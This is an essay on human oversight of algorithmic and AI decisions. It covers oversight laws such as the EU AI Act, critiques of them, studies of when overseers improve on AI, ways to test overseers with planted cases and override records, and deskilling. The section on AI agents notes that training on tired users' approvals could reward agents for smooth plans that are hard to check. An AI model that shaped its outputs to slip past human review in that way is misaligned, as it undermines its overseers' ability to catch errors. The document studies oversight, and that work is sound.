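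*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021), a survey of 41 policies, describes a similar rule in Washington State. The state requires "meaningful human review" when public agencies use face recognition to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision. As with the AI Act, an agency can meet these conditions without showing that its reviewers improve the decisions.

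### What the laws assume

All of these laws assume that overseers can tell when an output is wrong, yet few participants in the heart-sound experiment reported that their AI was failing. The laws also assume that overseers have enough time and information, but bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city generally made their decisions before the hearing began.

Overseers must also be free to disagree with the system. Spanish police officers may not lower a computed risk rating, and they seldom raise one. Overseers also have to stay competent after years of working with AI. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2025 study of endoscopists by Budzyń and colleagues as evidence that using AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it. Article 26 requires competence but sets no interval for checking that overseers still have it.

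### Green's case against human oversight

Green found two flaws in the 41 policies. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies require. Second, the policies therefore make faulty algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them. For example, a hospital could defend a sepsis alarm that misses two-thirds of cases by pointing out that a doctor makes every decision, even if the doctor has no reliable way to find the missed cases. The vendor could say that its product only gives advice, and nobody would be accountable for the alarm itself.

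Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and show that evidence supports any human oversight it plans. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, so critics would no longer have to show that its overseers were failing.

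The evidence from hospitals, courts and welfare agencies supports Green's demand for proof better than it supports the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. Endoscopists improved on their AI's accuracy, and the Colorado child-protection teams seem to have prevented harm when they had a risk score. Most of the mid-Atlantic judges did worse than their algorithm. These results would have been hard to predict from anyone's qualifications, which is a good reason to make each agency test its own arrangement.

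Such tests are expensive. Even the Colorado trial, with thousands of children, was barely large enough to detect a benefit. A small agency could not run a trial that size and would have to rely on results from places with different staff and tools.

Green's proposal also requires an agency to test only the change it wants to make. If the agency fails to prove its case, its staff go back to deciding without the algorithm, even though they may do worse and nobody has tested them. A fairer rule would require the agency to compare the algorithm alone, the staff alone and the two together.

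### Who takes the blame

M. C. Elish's *Moral crumple zones* (2019) describes people close to an automated system's failure who take the blame for it, although they had little control over the system. They protect the reputation of the technology and of the organization behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Green gives an example from Detroit, where officials blamed the people using face-recognition software for its failures.

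Following a recommendation can also protect a person from blame. Kentucky's bail recommendations may have made judges more lenient by letting them share the blame for a release. This protection may depend on how much power the overseer has. A judge can cite a policy that the legislature chose, but a junior officer who confirms a false match may have nobody else to blame.

A legal duty of oversight could make scapegoating easier, because it puts a named person in charge of catching errors. But Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for that person's competence, authority and support. If an untrained clerk approves a bad forecast, the hospital that gave the clerk the job has broken the rule.

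### Reasons for oversight besides accuracy

Defenders of human oversight can reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. People need a way to contest a decision, somebody has to answer for it, and many people feel that letting a machine decide their fate is an affront to their dignity. These reasons would remain even if the machine were more accurate than any person.

Someone who loses a benefit needs a reviewer who will listen to the objection and can change the result, but this does not require a person to approve every forecast. Under the GDPR, people subject to an automated decision based on a contract or their consent can demand human intervention and contest the outcome. Such a reviewer handles fewer cases than someone who approves every forecast and hears facts from the person affected that the algorithm may lack, so human judgment has a better chance of improving the decision.

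To be accountable for a decision, an overseer must be able to give the reasons for it as well as sign it. The analysts in Anthropic's trial gave sincere reasons, but these did not explain why they had chosen one option over the other. Dignity is harder to assess, because some people would object to a machine sentencing them even if it never made a mistake. But a hurried official who approves whatever the machine recommends does little to meet that objection.

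Another reply to Green is that the AI Act requires oversight to be effective and the overseer to have competence, training, authority and support. A deployer who appoints someone without authority would break the law even if every forecast turned out to be right.

This is a fair reading of the text, but it will matter only if authorities can tell whether the conditions exist. The evidence organizations offer so far seems thin. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often point to an organizational chart and assume it satisfies Article 26.

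### Two proposals for better oversight

Gaube and colleagues' framework divides effective oversight into conditions that an organization can check. Overseers need the right information to monitor a system, and they have to notice the warning signs in that information and interpret them correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and an intervention has to be possible in the time available.

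The framework helps identify the cause of a failure. Participants in the heart-sound experiment could already reject any recommendation, so giving them more authority would not have helped. But they had no running record of the AI's accuracy, and they may have blamed themselves when they disagreed with it. Showing them the AI's recent results might have helped.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three levels of success: taking over when the AI fails, catching its errors, and achieving better results together than either the person or the AI could alone. Article 14 requires oversight to aim to "prevent or minimise" risks but doesn't specify which level is enough. Many overseers in earlier studies would reach the second level, because they caught some errors, but not the third.

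The framework includes a template for recording who monitors what, who can intervene and how. When the researchers tried it on a hiring system, they found that two official overseers might each leave the work to the other. The AI Act's two-person rule carries the same risk, although requiring each person to confirm a match separately should reduce it. A completed template can reveal gaps like this, but not whether the overseers make good decisions.

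Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends less on one person overseeing a system than on relationships among colleagues, developers and the people affected by decisions. AI may weaken these relationships, because a professional who receives a confident answer has less reason to ask a colleague. The Colorado trial is consistent with this view, since its teams discussed each case until they agreed, but it did not compare them with individuals working alone. If Banks is right, a law that requires only that individual overseers be competent could miss much of what makes oversight work.

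### Whether AI agents wear overseers down

Users of AI agents often have to approve the agents' steps. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this work damages the abilities it requires. Agents produce more material than a person can review, so users start to approve steps without paying attention. Users also get less practice at the task itself, so they are least prepared when a rare failure requires them to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

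Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself. Developers often train AI systems on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training could reward agents for plans that are smooth and easy to skim, which would be harder to check properly.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people must authorize as it works. They also expect agents to improve faster than people can adjust. Others hope that better explanations and activity logs will help, but explanations can increase misplaced trust, and no display prevents exhaustion after hours of approving requests.

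The evidence for this decline is uneven. Some of it comes from software developers' own accounts, and the paper also cites a study of brain activity in people writing essays. Forecasts are also easier to follow than agents, since the overseer usually sees one number per case.

The paper also focuses on people who both use and oversee AI, which makes it hard to tell why their skills decline. The cause may be that they check an AI's work or that they have stopped doing the work themselves. If lack of practice is the main cause, regular work without AI should help, which is one of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose.

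### What could count as proof of competence

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that an overseer attended a course and has permission to reject an output. The physicians in Pakistan who were trained in AI would have passed such a check, yet wrong AI advice still lowered their scores.

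A regulator could instead ask for overseers' results on cases with known answers, including some the AI gets wrong. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors in an agent's output to see whether people catch them. The test would have to include correct outputs too, since an overseer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The regulator could also ask how overseers perform without AI, and check those results every year or two for any loss of skill.

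Records of overrides would be cheaper to collect but harder to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking how often people disagree with an AI agent, since a decline may mean they have stopped thinking critically. But people may also disagree less because they have learned that the AI is usually right, as may have happened with radiologists who used an AI to look for blood clots. To tell the difference, a regulator would need to know how the overridden cases turned out, which courts and child-protection agencies often cannot find out.

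Any such measure can also change the behaviour it records. Overseers who know that a regulator counts their overrides may override more often without improving their decisions. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge staff performance. A regulator could reduce that risk by asking for results by team, though a team's average might hide one person who approves everything.

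The AI Act does not require any of this evidence, and it sets no test, qualification or minimum score for overseers. The technical standards that will explain how to comply were still unpublished in July 2026, according to Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog. They will cover providers' obligations, but deployers are responsible for choosing competent overseers. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has a guideline on human oversight, but it covers Article 14, not the deployer's duty in Article 26.

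The July amendments require the Commission to issue guidelines that cover Article 26. The guidelines could specify what evidence of competence a deployer should have and whether a training certificate is enough.

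## Choosing, testing and limiting the person who decides

A training certificate shows only that someone took a course. Organizations that want stronger evidence can test staff before giving them authority over an AI's forecasts, or track the results of their decisions afterwards. They can also redesign the job so that less depends on one person's judgment. Testing people is difficult mainly because it takes many cases to tell whether an overseer is skilled or just lucky.

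### People who know their limits

In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) tested whether people who judge their own accuracy well benefit more from AI. They asked 732 US residents from an online panel to estimate the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. About two-thirds of participants, chosen at random, saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone.

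The researchers measured each person's ability and calibration from the photographs that person judged without AI help. Ability was the share of answers on the correct side of 50%. Calibration was the gap between average confidence and ability. Nearly 80% of participants were overconfident.

AI help raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. The table shows the expected accuracy of people one standard deviation above or below average on each trait, calculated from the researchers' estimates.

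| | Without AI | With AI | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| High ability, well calibrated | 70.1% | 75.5% | 5.4 |
| High ability, poorly calibrated | 69.8% | 72.4% | 2.6 |
| Low ability, well calibrated | 62.2% | 71.9% | 9.7 |
| Low ability, poorly calibrated | 61.8% | 68.8% | 7.0 |

Calibration hardly affected accuracy when people worked alone, but when they worked with the AI it mattered almost as much as ability. People of low ability who knew their limits ended up about as accurate as people of high ability who didn't. Overconfident people lost the most accuracy when the AI was right, and underconfident people when it was wrong. An employer who chose by final accuracy would prefer people who are both able and well calibrated.

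Good calibration may not be enough to justify overriding the AI, though. About 68% of participants with AI help did worse than they would have by copying the AI every time. The extra gain for well-calibrated people was also smaller among the radiologists whom Martin, one of Caplin's co-authors, studied.

Calibration is also hard to measure precisely. With 80 answers per person, as in the study by Caplin and colleagues, the margin of error on a participant's accuracy is about 10 percentage points either way, roughly as large as the average overconfidence. Cutting it to 5 points would take about 350 answers per person. The average gap between confidence and accuracy can also miss errors that cancel out. A doctor who is overconfident about hearts and underconfident about lungs could look perfectly calibrated.

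Training might help where selection can't. Caplin and colleagues cite evidence that training improves calibration, sometimes in less than an hour. They calculate that with perfect calibration, AI would narrow the gap between stronger and weaker performers by 61%, instead of the 34% they observed. Expecting that gain from training assumes that people who learn calibration in a course would use AI like people who were already well calibrated, which the experiment didn't test.

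### How long an override record has to be

An employer can also judge people by how their overrides turn out. Suppose both kinds of error are equally bad, so overrides help only if more than half of them are right. The employer wants an 80% chance of distinguishing someone with an override precision of $p$ from someone whose overrides are no better than coin flips, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of overrides needed is about

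$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2.$$

| Override precision | Overrides needed | Cases needed if the person overrides one in twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 15,660 |
| 60% | 194 | 3,880 |
| 70% | 47 | 940 |
| 80% | 20 | 400 |

By the same calculation, someone who overrides as poorly as the average IT worker, correctly only about one time in five, would stand out after about 20 overrides. Records are therefore more useful for finding people who do serious damage than for ranking people who are slightly good or slightly bad. Even the judges' records, which covered thousands of cases, were not enough to reliably identify the best tenth.

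Testing many people at once makes it more likely that someone will pass by luck. If 50 employees are all no better than chance at overriding AI forecasts, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will pass the test as a good overseer.

Pooling everyone's overrides gives an answer sooner, since twenty people with ten overrides each supply 200. But a pooled precision of 60% could mean that everyone is right 60% of the time, or that half the team is right 70% of the time and the other half is guessing. A compromise is to move each person's record towards the team average, and to move short records further. If $r$ is the person's own precision over $n$ overrides, $m$ is the team's average and $s$ is how much true precision typically varies between people, the best estimate is roughly

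$$m + \frac{s^2}{s^2 + m(1-m)/n}\,(r - m).$$

Suppose a team's overrides are right 55% of the time on average, and each person's true precision typically differs from that average by 10 points. Someone who was right in 7 of 10 overrides would then have an estimated precision of 59%, and someone who was right in 35 of 50 would have 65%. An employer who used the raw 70% for both would give too much authority to the person with the shorter record.

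### Planted cases and simulators

An employer can test the person who decides without waiting for outcomes by mixing cases with known answers into ordinary work. Some of these cases come with a right forecast and some with a wrong one, so the employer can measure how often the person catches wrong forecasts and how often they override right ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planted cases like these for AI agents.

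False overrides are harder to measure. In the earlier example of an AI that is right 95% of the time, an overseer could reject only about 2% of its correct answers without doing harm. To tell an overseer who rejects 5% from one who rejects 2%, the employer would need about 230 planted cases in which the AI is right.

Planted errors can also mislead if they are too frequent or too obvious. An employer has to plant a fair number to get a useful measurement, but frequent errors may keep people more alert than real work does, as the face-recognition results suggest. Invented errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, so the system's own past mistakes make better test material. In a hospital, the staff running the test must also ensure that no real patient receives treatment because of a planted forecast.

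A simulator replays old cases away from live work, so an employee can get through months of decisions in a few days. This suits radiologists, because a stored image holds most of what they would see on the job. It suits nurses and caseworkers less well, because a replay leaves out what they would notice in person, such as a patient's refusal to eat or a client's fear. Courts could replay only the cases of defendants whom a judge released, because nobody knows what the others would have done if released (the problem of selective labels).

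### Whether experts know something the algorithm doesn't

Before comparing individuals, an organization could ask whether its experts know anything relevant that its algorithm lacks. Comparing their accuracy with the algorithm's doesn't settle this, because experts can have private information and still do worse overall by using it badly. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a test that works as follows:

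1. Find pairs of past patients whose recorded data are identical. Any algorithm that uses only these data must give both patients the same forecast.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' decisions about the two patients, then count the errors across all pairs.
3. Repeat this many times. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than almost all of the swapped versions, the doctors must have used information outside the data.

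The researchers applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract, whom doctors had to either admit to hospital or discharge. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, adds up points for facts such as blood pressure and pulse. The researchers counted an admission as necessary if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as a mistake if the patient died or had to return within 30 days.

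Doctors admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% needed it, so their decisions were right 55% of the time. A rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time. The doctors were cautious and missed only about 1% of the patients who needed admission, compared with 2% for the rule.

Yet the doctors knew something that the score left out. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical data, the doctors admitted only one patient and only one needed admission. They admitted the patient who needed it in 42 of those 44 pairs, when chance would have given about 22.

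Doctors may have asked about blood-thinning medicine, for example, which makes severe bleeding more likely and isn't part of the score. If so, the hospital could add the medicine to the score instead of relying on doctors to remember it. The test therefore shows that the score leaves out useful information, but not that a doctor's override is the best way to use it. The test also covers the doctors as a group, so it can't identify which of them had the information.

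Admission might also have affected the outcomes, since a patient in hospital can get an urgent procedure more easily than one at home. This is less of a concern because a separate specialist usually decided on the procedure, and the researchers could see which discharged patients came back.

### Cases that algorithms cannot tell apart

Identical pairs become rare as the data get richer, and no two X-rays are identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Distinguishing the Indistinguishable*, therefore look for whole groups of cases that algorithms can't usefully tell apart. Let $X$ be the recorded data, $Y$ the outcome, and $f$ any algorithm from the set that a hospital could use. A group $S$ is indistinguishable if, for every such algorithm,

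$$|\mathrm{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)| \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is a small number. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, so within such a group none of the algorithms is much help in predicting who has the disease. The researchers then check whether the expert's judgment, $\hat{Y}$, still varies with the outcome inside the group. If it does, a forecast built from the expert's judgment will have a lower average squared error than any of the algorithms, by at least $4\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,\hat{Y})^2 - 2\alpha$.

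Suppose half of a group has a disease and no algorithm can tell which half, so $\alpha$ is zero. The best algorithm gives everyone a 50% chance, for a Brier score of 0.25. A doctor says "yes" to half of the group and is right 70% of the time. The covariance between the doctor's answers and the disease is 0.10, so the formula gives an improvement of $4 \times 0.10^2 = 0.04$. The hospital can achieve this by forecasting 70% when the doctor says "yes" and 30% when the doctor says "no", which lowers the Brier score to 0.21.

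Alur and colleagues compared three radiologists with eight algorithms from a public competition on 500 chest X-rays. An X-ray counted as showing atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, if most of a separate group of five radiologists thought it did. Overall, the three radiologists were no better than the algorithms. But in the 148 cases (29.6%) where all eight algorithms predicted atelectasis, the radiologists' opinions still helped to predict whether it was present.

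The error rates in the paper imply that 106 of these 148 patients had atelectasis and 42 did not. The table uses these numbers to calculate what would have happened if each radiologist had made the final decision.

| | Times the radiologist said "no" | Times this was right | Override precision | Accuracy in the 148 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms alone | – | – | – | 71.6% |
| Radiologist 1 | 35 | 18 | 51% | 72.3% |
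| Radiologist 2 | 49 | 20 | 41% | 65.5% |
| Radiologist 3 | 15 | 8 | 53% | 72.3% |

The paper describes the radiologists as outperforming every algorithm in this group, but it measures performance by correlation, which gives a score of zero to an algorithm that classifies everyone as a "yes". Measured by accuracy, two radiologists would have got one more case right out of 148, and the other would have got nine fewer right. Experts can therefore have information about the cases an algorithm can't tell apart and still not improve decisions by overriding it.

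The radiologists' opinions would be more useful as an extra input to the forecast. When the first radiologist said "no", 49% of the patients had atelectasis, compared with 79% when that radiologist said "yes". A hospital could order another test for the patients who got a "no" instead of choosing between the radiologist and the algorithm. But it would have to check these figures on new patients, and against something better than a panel of radiologists, who may make the same mistakes.

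### Delegation in an emergency department

The same method can show which cases to give to a person. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted the same patients with bleeding into seven groups that simple algorithms couldn't divide further. For each group, a hospital could admit everyone, discharge everyone or let the doctor decide, which gives $3^7 = 2{,}187$ possible rules.

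One cautious rule is to admit everyone in the highest-risk group and let doctors decide on the rest. This automates 7.6% of decisions but changes none of them, because doctors were already admitting all of these patients. A broader rule leaves only one group to doctors and automates 86% of decisions. Compared with the cautious rule, it lowers the share of patients admitted from 99.7% to 97.4% among those who need admission, and from 77.0% to 53.6% among those who don't.

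In every 1,000 patients, the bolder rule would avoid about 136 unnecessary admissions but miss about 10 more patients who needed to stay. It would be better overall only if missing such a patient were less than about 14 times as bad as an unnecessary admission. The rule would fall short of medical guidelines, which set a minimum of 99% for admitting patients who need to stay. The researchers also compared all 2,187 rules on one sample of 724 patients, and the best results in such a comparison are usually partly due to luck.

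### When people and AI together beat the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

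The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. The type of participant made no significant difference, and neither did showing explanations or the AI's confidence.

One research group covered by the meta-analysis ran the same experiment on different tasks. In sorting photographs of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people were right 81% of the time, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right only 55% of the time alone and 69% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at sensing when to trust themselves. If they are right, the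 case for an overseer weakens as AI improves, because AI becomes more accurate than people on more tasks.

The average loss occurred in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. When people created something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though this gain could be due to chance. In nearly all the experiments, the person saw the AI's answer and had the final say. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. Together, those three showed a gain of 0.22 standard deviations, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain.

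### Sending each case to one decider

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested delegation in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They collected 1,886 questions on subjects ranging from science to detecting deception, and compared a small language model, GPT-5-mini, with groups of three to five members of the public. On the questions used for the final comparison, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the groups' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time.

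The people were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of questions, so perfect delegation would have raised accuracy to nearly 78%. The best actual rule chose between their answers using both the AI's and the people's confidence, and reached 69.3%. It achieved less than a twentieth of the possible gain because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. In the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

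The researchers also tried showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with reasons, on the questions where the AI was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 points on questions the AI had got right and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from people adopting the AI's right answers rather than catching its wrong ones.

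The experiment was far too small to confirm a gain of 0.4 points, and experts might have corrected more of the AI's errors. But it shows that delegation requires a way to tell in advance where the person will do better. Suppose an AI is right 85% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time in the fifth of cases where it is least confident. A person who is right in 75% of those cases would raise overall accuracy to 88% by taking them over. If the AI's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the AI would be right in 85% of those cases too, and handing them to a person who is right in 75% of them would lower overall accuracy to 83%.

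*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point mathematically, for an AI that is good at some tasks and bad at others that look similar. The value of a signal that shows where the AI is unreliable equals the losses it lets people avoid, so the signal becomes less valuable as the AI improves.

Delegation is more likely to work than advice when such a signal exists and people use the AI's forecasts badly, as the radiologists did with middling probabilities. Advice is better when people can recognize on sight errors that no confidence score would reveal. Under delegation, a doctor never sees the cases the AI is confident about, so they can't notice an absurd forecast among them.

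An organization can also collect separate judgments and combine them by formula, so that no one has to decide when to override another judgment. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI systems were more accurate than either doctors or AI systems alone, because the two made different kinds of errors. This method removes the need to test who overrides well, but it saves no labour because every case still needs at least one full human diagnosis.

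### Checks on the override

An organization that gives one person the final say can still make bad overrides less likely. The easiest check is to require a written reason, but Kentucky's judges could meet that requirement with a couple of words. It would be more useful to ask what information the person has that the algorithm lacks. The organization could also use the answers to calculate override precision for each kind of reason across the whole staff, which takes far less time than building a record for each person. It might learn that overrides based on a recent change in the patient usually succeed, while those based on a general impression usually fail.

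Requiring a second reviewer to confirm each override can help more. The overseer in the earlier example lowered an AI's accuracy from 85% to 82.5% by rejecting 40% of its errors and 10% of its correct answers. If an override counted only when a second, equally skilled person independently made the same one, and the two people's mistakes were unrelated, the pair would reject 16% of the errors and only 1% of the correct answers. Accuracy would rise to about 86.6%. The second person would have to review only the cases the first wanted to override, about 15% of the total.

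Requiring a second reviewer to approve overrides helps less if that reviewer sees the first's decision and simply agrees. The requirement also lets through many forecast errors that one person acting alone would have corrected. Where a missed case could be fatal, a hospital might require a second opinion only for overrides that withhold treatment.

A cap on adjustments, like the one Dietvorst and colleagues tested, limits the damage from bad overrides but also blocks the most useful ones. If a shop manager knows that a promotion will add 40 sales the forecast missed, but is allowed to raise the forecast by only 10, it will still be 30 sales too low. A cap therefore works best with an exception for larger changes that a second person approves.

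### Remedies that raise acceptance

Many other remedies are meant to make people accept algorithms more readily. In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. On average, the remedies reduced it by 0.23 standard deviations. Changing the setting in which people encountered the algorithm worked best, with a reduction of 0.55 standard deviations. The researchers recommend further tests of two such changes: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and presenting the task as more objective.

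Neither change helps a person tell a good forecast from a bad one. Suppose one of them halves a person's overrides, both right and wrong. The overseer who rejected 40% of errors and 10% of correct answers would then reject 20% of errors and 5% of correct answers. The table shows the effect with a good AI and with one that has started to fail.

| | Accuracy before the remedy | Accuracy after the remedy |
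|---|---|---|
| AI right 85% of the time | 82.5% | 83.75% |
| AI right 60% of the time | 70% | 65% |

The remedy brings a small benefit while the AI works well and four times as much harm when the AI fails. Because the remedy makes staff resist a failing AI less, an organization that uses it should monitor the AI's accuracy centrally.

*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on skill and generative AI, notes that adding deliberate friction to a tool reduced over-reliance, although people liked the tool less. Friction, like other remedies for over-reliance, may also discourage people from following good advice. In the heart-sound experiment, asking people for their own judgment before showing them the AI's did not help.

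A person with accurate beliefs about the AI would avoid delegating too much or too little to it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker using an AI that is right 65% of the time. A worker who thinks it is right 70% of the time delegates too much, and one who thinks it is right 60% of the time does too much of the work themselves. Training could therefore focus on where a particular system succeeds and fails, since a general course did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan.

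### Keeping the overseer competent

A person who passes every test today may do worse after years of working with AI. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies done without AI at several hospitals. *When AI performs, what remains?* reports that doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards.

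A fall of six points would be serious, since doctors would be finding removable growths (adenomas) in six fewer patients out of every hundred. But the study was observational, so it can't show that AI caused the fall. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. A stronger test would randomly assign some endoscopists to start using AI later than others and compare the two groups' unaided work over the same months.

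An endoscopist would be unlikely to notice such a decline. A hospital would need about 825 unaided examinations from before the change, and the same number from after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. It would have to pool examinations by many doctors, whose rates may not all have fallen equally.

A different risk for people who are still learning is that they never acquire the skill. In a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, described in the same review, AI improved the drafts of junior lawyers more than those of senior ones. But on a later task without AI, the benefit was concentrated among the senior lawyers, and the juniors showed no average gain. So someone who works well with an AI may not have learned enough to oversee it.

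Losing a skill isn't always a problem. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that slower mental arithmetic matters little, because calculators are highly reliable and the skill is narrow. But an organization needs an overseer's skill most when the AI is wrong. A doctor who can no longer find a growth unaided can't tell when the AI has missed one.

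Regular practice without AI, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend, would also show how each person's skill and calibration are changing. But if the AI improves care, patients examined without it get worse care so that the doctor can practice. Doctors could avoid this by using recorded examinations with known findings to practice recognizing growths on a screen, but they can't use recordings to practice moving the camera to bring a growth into view.
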